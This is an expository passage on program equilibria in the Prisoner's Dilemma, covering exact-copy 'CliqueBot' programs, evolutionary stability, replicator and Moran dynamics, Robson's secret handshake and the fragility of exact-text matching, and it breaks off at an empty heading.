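# The evolution of cooperating programs, and whether selection can produce program equilibria

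## Programs that read each other and populations that evolve

A program equilibrium is a set of computer programs, each able to read the others' source code, in which no player gains by submitting a different program. The concept belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is best known for its effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each choose sensibly both do badly. When the players submit programs that can read each other before playing, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, even if the players meet only once.

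Knowing that an equilibrium exists doesn't tell us how anyone would reach it. People who write programs might reason their way to it. Programs might also evolve toward it without anyone understanding the game, if programs that earn more leave more copies and copying errors produce new programs. Evolutionary game theory can be used to study whether this process leads to cooperating programs, and to which ones. The field took shape in the 1970s as a theory of animal conflict, and economists and philosophers now also apply it to imitation and learning.

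### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied its name and story. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the game, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers both the same bargain. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

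In numbers, let a player who cooperates pay a cost of 1 and thereby give the other player a benefit of 3, while a player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs to the player choosing the row are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, sets out the standard case for defecting. Defection guarantees at least 0, whereas cooperation can end in −1. Defection also strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does, because it always saves the cost of 1. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices in which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players end with 0 when both could have had 2. Repeating the game a fixed and known number of times does not lead to cooperation,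 though an uncertain number of rounds can.

Howard traces an old counterargument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Two fully rational players in identical positions will reason identically, so they will make the same decision. The real choice is therefore between 2 and 0, and both should cooperate. Many people find this suspicious, because one player's decision does not cause the other's. Instead of arguing about free will and backwards causation, Howard proposed a model in which computer programs replace the players and each program can read the other.

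### Programs as players

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the opponent's program as input and returns an action, here "cooperate" or "defect". The players then receive the payoffs in the table. Recent work, such as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), also calls this an open-source game. If the players submit programs *p* and *q*, the first plays *p*(*q*) and the second plays *q*(*p*). The pair is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs, meaning that neither player can earn more by changing only their own program.

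The programs have to finish running, or they produce no action to score. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, the paper that named the concept, ensures this by allowing only programs without loops. Another solution is to treat a program that never halts as if it had defected.

Two programs ignore what they read. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. A more interesting one compares texts:

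```
read the opponent's text
if the opponent's text is identical to my own text:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

Howard called this exact-copy program MIRROR, and much of the later literature calls it CliqueBot. When both players submit it, each program finds that the other matches and cooperates, so each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the comparison fails and the remaining exact-copy program defects. The deviating player then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the two copies form a program equilibrium with full cooperation.

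The dominance argument still holds for actions, since defecting is better than cooperating against any fixed action of the opponent. But a player in a program game chooses a text, and the opponent's action depends on that text. DefectBot is not dominant in the program game, because against an exact-copy program it earns 0, while a copy would earn 2.

The program in the pseudocode cannot compare its opponent with "my own text" by carrying a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to contain itself. Howard instead splits the text into a set of instructions and a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text consists of the quoted words followed by the same words in quotation marks. Only the program's own text has this form. Howard also printed a version in BASIC, in which the first eighteen lines carry out the comparison, the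 next eighteen repeat those lines as data, and a final line marks the end. Programmers call texts that reproduce themselves in this way quines.

Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives the exact-copy program from a more general result in the theory of computation, the recursion theorem. Roughly, for any computable rule that mentions the code number of the program following it, some program follows that rule with its own number filled in. Programs can therefore refer to their own code in any ordinary programming language, so giving each program its own text as an extra input, as some authors do, adds no new ability.

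Several people found the exact-copy program independently. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits Preston McAfee's unpublished 1984 paper and Howard's 1988 article with the first demonstrations, and Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book and Tennenholtz's 2004 article with later ones. Howard learned of McAfee's result only as the 1988 article was going to press. The economist Ken Binmore had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a whole program) written on their foreheads, and Howard took from him the idea that players might recognise each other's type. Tennenholtz connected the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

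All of these programs rely on literal identity of text, which makes the equilibrium fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two slightly different versions of CliqueBot defect against each other. Later programs avoid this by proving something about the opponent's behaviour or by simulating the opponent.

### What programs can sustain

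Cooperation is far from the only outcome that programs can hold in place. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, after a family of similar results about repeated games. It applies to any game with finitely many players and actions. A set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It is *feasible*: the players could produce it by choosing their actions, or probabilities over their actions, independently of one another.
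- It is *individually rational*: each player receives at least the minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible.

The proof generalises the exact-copy program. All players submit the same text, which contains each player's agreed strategy and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, each program plays its player's agreed strategy. If one player's text differs, the other programs punish that player by holding them to the minimax payoff, so no player can gain by deviating.

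In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the minimax payoff is 0, because the best response to an opponent who always defects is to defect too. If the first player cooperates with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, their expected payoffs are 3*q* − *p* and 3*p* − *q*. Every pair of probabilities that gives both players an expected payoff of at least 0 corresponds to some program equilibrium. These pairs include mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and a very lopsided bargain in which the first player always cooperates and the second does so a third of the time, which gives the first 0 and the second 2⅔.

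Later theorems widened the range. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to correlated play, in which the players' random choices may depend on one another. The paper itself covers general programs by discounting payoffs for the computing time the programs use. But a wider range makes it harder to predict what would actually happen. The theorem permits nearly every outcome from universal defection to universal cooperation and gives no reason to expect one over another. Many game theorists hoped that evolution would select among equilibria.

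### Stability in a population

In a large population, each member carries a program, and members meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Programs that earn higher payoffs reproduce more. Let *u*(*s*, *t*) be program *s*'s payoff against program *t*, and suppose nearly everyone carries *s* when a few mutants carrying *m* appear.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the central concept in 1973. In the formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives, a strategy *s* is evolutionarily stable if, for every different strategy *m*, one of these conditions holds:

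- *u*(*s*, *s*) > *u*(*m*, *s*)
- *u*(*s*, *s*) = *u*(*m*, *s*) and *u*(*s*, *m*) > *u*(*m*, *m*)

While mutants are rare, almost every meeting is with *s*, so the strategy that earns more against *s* normally does better overall. The rare meetings with mutants matter only if the two strategies earn the same against *s*. Replacing the last ">" with "≥" gives a weaker property called neutral stability. No rare mutant can outdo a neutrally stable strategy, but some may do just as well.

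The exact-copy program passes the stricter test. Copies earn 2 against each other, while any other program earns at most 0 against the exact-copy program, which defects against every program whose text differs from its own.

If mutants of a single kind make up a share ε of the population, they earn at most 2ε on average, all of it from one another, while the exact-copy programs earn at least 2(1 − ε). The established program therefore stays ahead as long as the mutants make up less than half the population. Howard had already concluded in 1988 that a small group of invaders would do badly and die off within a few generations.

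However, an evolutionarily stable program need not produce the best outcome. Suppose a program compares texts in the same way but cooperates with its copies only one time in ten. It is also evolutionarily stable, because copies earn 0.2 from each other and every other program still earns at most 0 against them. But it is stable by a smaller margin, since a fully cooperative exact-copy program overtakes it after exceeding one eleventh of the population, about 9%.

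DefectBot is a program equilibrium as well, since nothing earns more than 0 against a program that always defects. If the only alternative is CooperateBot, DefectBot is even evolutionarily stable, because the mutant earns −1 against it. The availability of exact-copy programs changes this. Nakayama sets out the comparison as a game with three strategies, which looks as follows on the payoffs used here (the entries are the row program's earnings):

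| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact-copy program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exact-copy program** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Two DefectBots are in equilibrium and so are two exact-copy programs, but Nakayama finds that only the exact-copy program is evolutionarily stable. Against DefectBot, both programs earn 0, so which one does better depends on the rare meetings with exact-copy mutants, where DefectBot earns 0 and the exact-copy program earns 2. DefectBot is therefore not neutrally stable either. When exact-copy programs form any share *x* of a large population, they earn 2*x* on average and DefectBot earns 0. DefectBot can look neutrally stable if there is only a single exact-copy mutant, because that mutant has no copy to meet and earns the same as the defectors around it.

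Neutral stability in the proper sense occurs wherever programs ignore differences in wording. If a program treats a text variant of itself (a program with the same rule but different wording) just as it treats itself, the two earn the same in every meeting. Neither can then drive the other out, and neither can be evolutionarily stable. The exact-copy program avoids this only by defecting against its own text variants, which makes it both strictly stable and fragile.

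### How shares change over time

The tests above concern a population that has already settled on one program. Describing the road there takes a model of change, and the most common one is the replicator dynamics. If *x*ᵢ is the share of program *i*, *f*ᵢ its average payoff in the current population, and *f̄* the average payoff of the whole population, then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

A program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the equation also divides by average fitness, which changes the speed but not the direction.) In a population of CooperateBots and DefectBots, let *x* be the share of CooperateBots. CooperateBots earn 3*x* − 1, DefectBots earn 3*x*, and the population average is 2*x*. The equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*), which is negative for every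 mixed population, so cooperation declines even when 99% of the programs are CooperateBots.

The replicator equation can also describe imitation, without births or deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the same equation follows if each person occasionally looks at a randomly chosen other person and adopts their strategy with a probability proportional to how much better that person did. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, which is a major limitation when the strategies are programs, because the equation can change the shares of programs already present but can't introduce new ones.

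The equation also treats the population as infinitely large, so chance plays no part in it. The Moran process is the standard model for a finite population of *N* members. At each step, one member, chosen with probability proportional to its success, leaves a copy that replaces a member picked at random. Since payoffs can be negative, modellers first add a baseline that keeps every member's success above zero. The process continues until the whole population descends from a single original member.

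If all programs earn the same, chance alone decides whose descendants eventually make up the whole population. This process is called drift. Each of the *N* programs is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a new mutant that earns the same as the rest takes over with probability 1/*N*. A lone exact-copy program among DefectBots starts in this position, because it earns 0 like the others until a second copy exists.

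### Four separate claims

Discussions of cooperating programs can easily confuse four claims that need different kinds of evidence. One is that a cooperative equilibrium *exists*, which McAfee and Howard showed for the Prisoner's Dilemma in the 1980s with a single program. Another is that the equilibrium *resists invasion*. The exact-copy program resists invasion strictly, while any program that also cooperates with variants of its own text can resist it only neutrally.

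Neither of the other two claims implies that selection can *reach* the equilibrium from somewhere else. DefectBot and the exact-copy program are both equilibria, and where a population ends up depends on where it starts, which programs mutation supplies and how large the population is. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. In its simulations of replicator dynamics with a library of eight fully transparent programs, every run from a randomly drawn starting mixture ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of runs ended that way. The starting mixture influenced which cooperative programs survived. But people had written all the programs in advance, and all were available from the start. The simulations therefore show how existing cooperators and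 defectors compete, but not whether cooperators would ever arise in a population of defectors.

The remaining claim is that cooperation lasts. Stability against rare mutants does not guarantee this, because mutants in a finite population occasionally become common by luck, and even unlikely sequences of events occur given enough time. Neutral stability is weaker still, since it allows mutants that do equally well to spread by drift. For example, a program that cooperates with everyone who cooperates with it earns 2 when paired with CooperateBot, and so does CooperateBot. CooperateBot can therefore drift upward in number until DefectBot can exploit the population.

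## How a program that recognises its copies can invade a population of defectors

In a population of DefectBots, a lone CooperateBot loses 1 in every meeting because it cooperates and gets nothing in return. A lone exact-copy program avoids this loss by defecting. It earns 0, the same as the DefectBots around it, so whether it leaves any copies depends only on chance.

Once there are two copies, they earn 2 whenever they meet each other and 0 otherwise, while DefectBots go on earning 0 from everyone. The copies risk nothing, because they never cooperate with a program that will defect. As their number rises, they meet more often and their advantage grows. The obstacle is that the copies are at first so rare that they almost never meet.

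### Growth in a very large population

Let *x* be the share of exact-copy programs, with DefectBots making up the rest. The copies then earn 2*x* on average, and the average payoff of the whole population is 2*x*². The replicator equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(2*x* − 2*x*²) = 2*x*²(1 − *x*)

This is positive for every share between 0 and 1, so the copies spread however small their starting share. But the square makes their spread very slow at first. At a share of one in a thousand, the number of copies grows by only about 0.2% per unit of time.

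Integrating the equation gives the time needed to get from a share *x*₀ to a share *x*₁:

*t* = ½ [1/*x*₀ − 1/*x*₁ + ln(*x*₁/(1 − *x*₁)) − ln(*x*₀/(1 − *x*₀))]

For example, the copies take ½(1000 − 2 + 0 + 6.9), or about 502 units of time, to grow from a share of 0.001 to one half. They need 451 of these units to reach 1%, another 46 to reach 10%, and 5 more to reach half. From there they reach 99.9% in about 4 units. A mutant that earned 2 more than the DefectBots in every meeting would get from 0.001 to one half in 3.5 units. The equation doesn't set the length of a unit, so only comparisons between these times are meaningful.

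The simulations in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* show the same slow start. In the library of ten programs, 23 of 1,000 populations were still at full defection after a billion units of time. That library includes DupocBot, which cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and a program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. Against that program, DefectBot earns 3 and DupocBot earns 0, which can make DupocBot very rare. Once the remaining programs all defect against DupocBot, it earns something only when it meets its own copies, and the equation above applies. DupocBot would need about 500 million units of time to grow from one billionth of the population to half.

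Populations drawn from the library of eight programs may also get stuck in defection. They all ended in cooperation under one assumption about an unsolved problem in proof length, but under the opposite assumption, 41 of 1,000 were still at full defection after a billion units. Most starting mixtures avoid this outcome only because they already contain many cooperative programs.

The invasion also depends on a lone copy earning exactly as much as the defectors. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, classify games between two strategies by how their shares change. In some games one strategy grows at every share, and in others each strategy grows only when its share is above a threshold. The game between DefectBot and the exact-copy program is on the border between these cases, because the copies' threshold is exactly zero. Suppose that comparing texts lowers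 a program's payoff by 0.02 per meeting. The copies then earn 2*x* − 0.02, where *x* is their share of the population, and they decline whenever that share is below 1%. Even a small loss from comparing texts would therefore stop a rare mutant from spreading in a very large population.

### Luck in a small population

In a finite population, a lone mutant's descendants usually die out. But they can become fairly common by luck, which gets them past the stage where they are too rare for selection to help much.

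For example, suppose a Moran process has 100 members, and each member's chance of being chosen to reproduce is proportional to its fitness, which is 1 plus its average payoff. DefectBots have fitness 1. If there are *j* exact-copy programs, each has *j* − 1 copies among the other 99 members, so its fitness is 1 + 2(*j* − 1)/99.

Traulsen and Hauert calculate the chance of a takeover from a ratio γⱼ. It divides the probability that the number of mutants falls by one by the probability that it rises by one. In a Moran process this equals the residents' fitness divided by the mutants' fitness:

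γⱼ = 1 / (1 + 2(*j* − 1)/99)

A single mutant takes over the whole population with probability

ρ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ₉₉)

For a neutral mutant, every γ is 1, so the denominator is 100 and the fixation probability is 0.01. For the exact-copy program, γ₁ is also 1 because a lone copy has no advantage, but γ₂ is 0.98 and γ₅₀ is about 0.50, so the later products shrink quickly. The denominator is about 10.2, which gives a probability of about 0.098.

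Roughly one exact-copy mutant in ten thus takes over, even though each starts with no advantage. The chance of a takeover rises to about 20% with two copies, 47% with five and 80% with ten. A lone CooperateBot has no chance on these assumptions, because its payoff of −1 reduces its fitness to zero and it never reproduces.

The reverse takeover is practically impossible. A single DefectBot replaces a population of exact-copy programs with probability 0.098 times the product of all 99 ratios, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. Traulsen and Hauert explain that when mutations are rare, a population spends more of its time in the state that is harder for mutants to overturn. If DefectBot and one exact-copy program were the only possibilities, the population would spend almost all its time cooperating. This depends on accurate copying, because an exact-copy program with an error in its text no longer recognises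 the others.

The probability depends considerably on population size and the strength of selection. With 10,000 members it falls to about 0.011, which is still more than a hundred times the neutral value of 0.0001. With 100 members and payoffs that count for only a tenth as much toward fitness, it is about 0.034, compared with a neutral value of 0.01.

### Meeting one's own kind more often

So far every program has met partners at random. In many populations, similar individuals meet more often than they would by chance, for example because offspring stay near their parents. Biologists call this assortment.

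A simple way to model it is to let each program meet its own type with an extra probability *r* and a random member of the population otherwise. An exact-copy program then meets a copy with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and its share changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = 2*x*(1 − *x*)[*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*]

When *x* is tiny, the term in square brackets is close to *r*, so the copies initially grow at a rate of 2*r*. Even slight assortment therefore replaces the very slow start with exponential growth. It also lets the copies spread when reading lowers their payoff by less than 2*r*.

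CooperateBot needs a much higher *r* to spread. Its average payoff is 3[*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*] − 1, while DefectBot, which meets a CooperateBot with probability (1 − *r*)*x*, earns 3(1 − *r*)*x*. The difference is 3*r* − 1 for any *x*, so CooperateBot spreads only if *r* is greater than 1/3, the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit.

The next table shows how long each program takes to grow from 0.001 to one half among DefectBots in the replicator model, again as an illustration:

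| Extra probability *r* | Exact-copy program | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 502 | declines |
| 0.01 | 122 | declines |
| 0.1 | 24 | declines |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a general treatment of such correlated encounters in the 1994 article *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*. In the standard model, a strategy's chance of meeting another strategy *t* is *t*'s share of the population. Skyrms replaced this share with *p*(*t* | *s*), the probability of meeting *t* given that one plays *s*. The average payoff of *s* is then the sum of *p*(*t* | *s*)*u*(*s*, *t*) over all strategies *t*. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey calculated the value of an act in the same way in *The Logic of Decision*, weighting each outcome by its probability given that act. If each strategy only ever meets itself, cooperators earn 2 and defectors earn 0, so cooperation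 takes over even though defection strictly dominates it.

This resembles Rapoport's argument that two identical reasoners will make the same choice, and so are choosing between a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. In a population, the argument doesn't depend on any special view of rationality, because cooperators who mostly meet other cooperators leave more offspring than defectors.

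Recognition reduces the need for assortment. An unconditional cooperator has to meet its own kind often enough to make up for its losses to defectors. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself avoids those losses, even when it meets other programs at random.

### Robson's secret handshake

In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson described the same route out of a bad equilibrium for mutants that can't read their opponents but can send a signal. He considers any game with several evolutionarily stable strategies that earn different payoffs, where a population may be stuck at one of the worse ones. Robson adds a mutant that sends a signal, which doesn't reduce its payoff, and checks whether its opponent sends it too. The mutant plays the strategy of a better equilibrium if the opponent sends the signal, and the old equilibrium strategy otherwise.

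Robson illustrates the idea with a coordination game, in which players do well by choosing the same action. Two players earn 1 each if both choose X, 2 each if both choose Y, and 0 if they choose differently. Everyone would prefer a population that plays Y, but a population that plays X is evolutionarily stable, because a rare mutant playing Y earns 0 in almost every meeting while the residents earn 1. Y spreads only once its share exceeds one third. Heller and Kuzmics (2021), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, point out that all pure equilibria of coordination games, those in which nobody randomises, are evolutionarily stable. Evolution without signals therefore explains why people coordinate, but not why they would coordinate on the better action.

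Robson's mutant doesn't need to reach the threshold. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Resident (plays X) | Signalling mutant |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident (plays X)** | 1 | 1 |
| **Signalling mutant** | 1 | 2 |

The mutant loses nothing against residents, because it plays X with them, and it gains 1 whenever it meets another mutant. If mutants make up a share *x* of the population, they earn 1 + *x* on average and residents earn 1, so d*x*/d*t* = *x*²(1 − *x*). Exact-copy programs spread among DefectBots in the same way but twice as fast, because they gain 2 instead of 1 when they meet each other.

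The signal greatly raises a mutant's chance of taking over a small population. In the Moran process with 100 members and fitness 1 plus payoff, a mutant that always plays Y without the signal has about a one-in-a-million chance of taking over. The signalling mutant's probability is about 0.053, about five times that of a neutral mutant.

The new state is also stable against the obvious ways of going back. If a player stops signalling, everyone else plays X against them, and they can earn at most 1. A player who signals but then plays X earns 0 because the others play Y, so nobody gains by signalling falsely.

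But letting players communicate does not by itself remove a bad equilibrium. Heller and Kuzmics note that every equilibrium of the original game survives as a "babbling" equilibrium, in which players ignore each other's messages. Robson's argument depends on a mutant that responds to a signal the residents neither use nor react to. If residents already sent every available signal, a mutant could not identify its own kind.

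The payoffs matter as well. Suppose a player who chooses X against Y now earns 1.5 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. Both X and Y remain stable, and the game is a version of the Stag Hunt, in which hunting a stag together gives the highest payoff but hunting hares alone is safer. Players who intend to play X now want their opponents to play Y, so they have a reason to give the signal falsely. Game theorists call such a game "not self-signalling". Amaya (2004) modelled players who adjust what they say often but can change their available actions only occasionally. In that model, talk leads to the better equilibrium if the game is self-signalling. Otherwise both equilibria remain stable. *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information* (Skyrms, 2002) also examines costless signals in the Stag Hunt, because some theorists had dismissed such signals in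 games where the players' interests don't fully coincide.

Heller and Kuzmics extend the handshake argument to players who disagree about the best outcome and know only their own preferences. They ask which equilibria would survive if players could always talk again and switch together to something better for both. In their basic model, players in these equilibria always coordinate, choose the action they both prefer if there is one, and reveal which action they prefer but not how strongly. When their preferences conflict, the outcome generally isn't efficient, because it can't depend on who cares more. The handshake can therefore move a population away from an outcome that everyone dislikes, but it helps less when there is no outcome that everyone prefers.

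### Source code as a signal

An exact-copy program among DefectBots behaves much like Robson's mutant. It defects against DefectBots, as in the old equilibrium, and cooperates with copies of itself, which gives both a better outcome. Its text serves as the signal. DefectBots ignore the text, so a rare mutant loses nothing by displaying it.

Mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike playing Y in the coordination game, is not an equilibrium of the underlying game. Wiseman and Yilankaya, in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, find that mutants with a secret handshake can invade a population that always defects, even when sending the signal reduces their payoff. But Robson concludes that the improvement in the one-shot game can only be temporary, because a defector that copies the signal can exploit those that cooperate in response to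 it. In the repeated game, however, Robson's argument seems to make the eventual evolution of cooperation inevitable.

Comparing complete source code prevents this form of cheating. A mutant can keep a signal while changing the behaviour that follows it, but the complete text of a program determines what the program does. A defector that copied the whole text of an exact-copy program would become one and cooperate with the others. If it copied only part of the text, the comparison would fail and the exact-copy programs would defect against it. This assumes that each program reads the code its opponent really runs. If a player could display one text and run another, defectors could copy the displayed text just as they could any other signal.

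The number of possible program texts is also almost unlimited, so a new program that recognises only exact copies of itself can always have a text that no other program has. If programs instead use a short list of signals, the population might already use every one. But many differently written programs can share a signal, while exact comparison fails to recognise even a copy with a harmless change to its text.

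## Why one exact text is hard to reach and to keep

Exact-copy programs can take over a population of DefectBots because they recognise one another, but only if they all have the same text. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for rejecting programs that differ from it only in formatting or programming language. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, cite a remark by LaVictoire and colleagues that the exact-copy test is too fragile for practical use. In an evolving population, this fragility makes cooperation harder to establish, maintain and improve.

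### Many wordings of one rule

Suppose a population consists entirely of exact-copy programs, but in *K* different wordings. They all follow the same rule, but programs with different wordings defect against each other. A program whose wording has share *x*ᵢ of the population earns 2*x*ᵢ on average, so if all the wordings are equally common, every program earns 2/*K*. With ten wordings that is 0.2, a tenth of what the same programs would earn if they all had one text.

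Equal shares don't last, because under the replicator dynamics any two wordings *i* and *j* satisfy

d/d*t* ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ) = 2(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)

The more common of two wordings therefore outgrows the other, and does so faster as its lead widens. In this model, the wording that starts with the largest share always takes over the whole population. If one of ten wordings starts at 11% and the other nine split the rest equally, the leader reaches half the population in about 12 units of time. It wins only because of its early lead, which may come from having appeared first or from luck.

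Differences in wording also slow the invasion of a population of defectors by exact-copy programs. If ten equally common wordings start with a combined share of 0.001, each program meets a copy of itself only a tenth as often as it would if all shared a single text. Their combined share takes about 5,000 units of time to reach one half, instead of 502. In a small population, each newly written exact-copy program starts as a lone mutant, no matter how many exact-copy programs with other wordings are already present.

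Once one text has taken over, another wording almost never replaces it. In the Moran process with 100 members, a lone text variant replaces a population of exact-copy programs less than one time in a trillion, whereas it replaces a population of DefectBots about one time in ten.

The simulations in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* can't show any of this because each program in their library has only one wording.

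### Errors in copying

New wordings also arise when a program is copied inaccurately. In a simple model of this, each new copy is altered with probability *u*, and no other program recognises an altered copy. Let *q* be the share of programs that still have the exact text. Those programs earn 2*q* on average and the altered ones earn 0, so with fitness equal to 1 plus payoff, the exact text's share in the next generation is

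*q*′ = (1 − *u*)*q*(1 + 2*q*) / (1 + 2*q*²)

The share stays the same if *q*′ = *q*, which for any share above zero means that

2*q*² − 2(1 − *u*)*q* + *u* = 0

For *u* = 0.1 this equation has two solutions, about 0.84 and 0.06. The larger one is the share of the population that the text holds once it is established. Only about 71% of meetings are then between two unaltered programs, so the average payoff is 1.4 instead of 2. The smaller one is the share below which the text loses more copies to errors than it gains from cooperation, and so dies out.

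Without errors the threshold is zero. For small *u* it is roughly *u*/2, so even rare errors stop a single mutant from spreading in a very large population. In a small population, the text can still pass the threshold by chance. With 100 members, selection starts to favour the text at two copies if *u* is 0.01 and at seven copies if *u* is 0.1.

As *u* rises, the two solutions move closer together. They meet at *u* = 2 − √3, or about 0.27, where the exact text makes up about 37% of the population. Above that error rate the exact text can't persist, so a slight increase in errors can reduce its share from more than a third of the population to zero.

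Longer programs are more exposed because each character is another chance for an error. If each character is miscopied with probability μ, a text of *L* characters is altered with probability *u* = 1 − (1 − μ)^*L*. The table shows what happens if one character in a thousand is miscopied:

| Length in characters | Copies with an error | Share once established | Share needed to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
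| 100 | 9.5% | 85% | 6% |
| 200 | 18% | 69% | 13% |
| 300 | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| 400 | 33% | cannot persist | – |

The length limit at this error rate is about 312 characters. An exact-copy program that contains a quotation of its own instructions is about twice as long as the instructions alone, which makes it more vulnerable to such errors.

An altered copy of Howard's self-quoting program may go unrecognised even by its own offspring, because a single error means that its two halves, the instructions and the quotation of them, no longer match. If the error is in the quotation, the program looks for a text that differs from its own. If the error is in the instructions but they still work, the program goes on looking for the original text. It then cooperates with unaltered programs, which defect against it, so it earns −1 from them. To recognise its own copies, an altered program would need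 matching errors in both halves. Programs that receive their own text as an extra input avoid this problem, but a harmless error still turns them into a rare variant, which loses to the common one.

Manfred Eigen's model of self-copying sequences, which Jain and Seetharaman (2011) review in *Nonlinear deterministic equations in biological evolution*, has a similar limit. In its simplest version, one "master sequence" reproduces *W*₀ times as fast as all others and persists as long as the average number of errors per copy is below ln *W*₀. An exact-copy program has a fitness of 3 in a population made up entirely of its copies, where an altered program has a fitness of 1. A master sequence with that advantage could tolerate about 1.1 errors per copy. The exact-copy program can tolerate only about 0.31, because its advantage shrinks as its share of the population falls, while a master sequence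 keeps its full advantage even when rare.

In models of language change, a language also has an advantage when it is common, because it is more useful the more people speak it. Tavares, Telo da Gama and Nunes (2007), in *Coherence thresholds in models of language change and evolution*, studied two competing languages. Speakers benefit from each neighbour who shares their language, and learners pick up the wrong language with probability *u*. In a large population where all people are neighbours, one language stays dominant only if *u* is below 1/4, close to the 0.27 for exact-copy programs. But the threshold rose to 1/2 under two other rules for how people change languages, and it fell when each person had only a few neighbours. The 0.27 figure therefore also depends on how programs are copied and which programs they meet.

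Errors do less damage in these models of language learning than in the exact-copy model, because a learner who makes a mistake still speaks a language that other people understand. In the many-language version that Jain and Seetharaman describe, sufficiently accurate learning makes an even mixture unstable, and one language takes over. In the exact-copy model, an altered program has no partners, so a population without the exact text is stable against a few copies of it at any error rate above zero.

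### Locked into a poor agreement

The text that takes over may also be one that cooperates too little. Suppose the copies of text A cooperate with each other half the time, at random, and the copies of text B always cooperate with each other. Copies of A then earn ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 from each other, and both texts defect against everything else. The row program's payoffs are:

| | Text A | Text B |
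|---|---|---|
| **Text A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Text B** | 0 | 2 |

If A starts with 70% of the population, it earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A therefore takes over, even though everyone would earn more if B did. B wins only if it starts with more than a third of the population.

These are the payoffs of Robson's coordination game, so a lone B among A programs has the same tiny chance of taking over as a lone mutant without a signal has in that game. Reading source code makes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma stable, but it also creates a new coordination problem over which text to use.

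A population is harder to change when it has less to gain from the change. If copies of the established text earn *a* from each other, B grows only if its share of the population is more than *a*/(*a* + 2). This threshold is a third if *a* is 1 and 47% if *a* is 1.8. For DefectBot, *a* is 0 and so is the threshold, so a population can leave complete defection much more easily than partial cooperation.

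Robson's handshake does not avoid this threshold. According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), a handshake works if the residents do not see the mutants' messages or do not benefit from seeing them. DefectBots meet this condition.

Exact-copy programs keep out better programs as effectively as they keep out defectors, because they defect against any text that differs from their own. If a handshake mutant cooperated with A programs half the time, as they do with each other, they would still defect against it and it would lose 0.5 per meeting. If it defected against them instead, it would earn 0, while they earn 1 from each other. The mutant also can't use a signal that A programs overlook, because its text is the signal and they compare all of it.

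Assortment can break the lock-in only if it is strong. If programs meet their own type with an extra probability *r*, a few B programs earn about 2*r* while the A programs around them earn about 1, so B spreads from a very small share only if *r* is greater than 1/2. By contrast, any *r* above zero gives exact-copy programs an initial advantage over DefectBots.

Frequent copying errors can also break it. In the copying-error model, A can persist only up to an error rate *u* of about 0.17, while B can persist up to 0.27. Between those rates, a population could lose A and later settle on B, although B would still have to become common enough to grow.

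### Crozier's paradox

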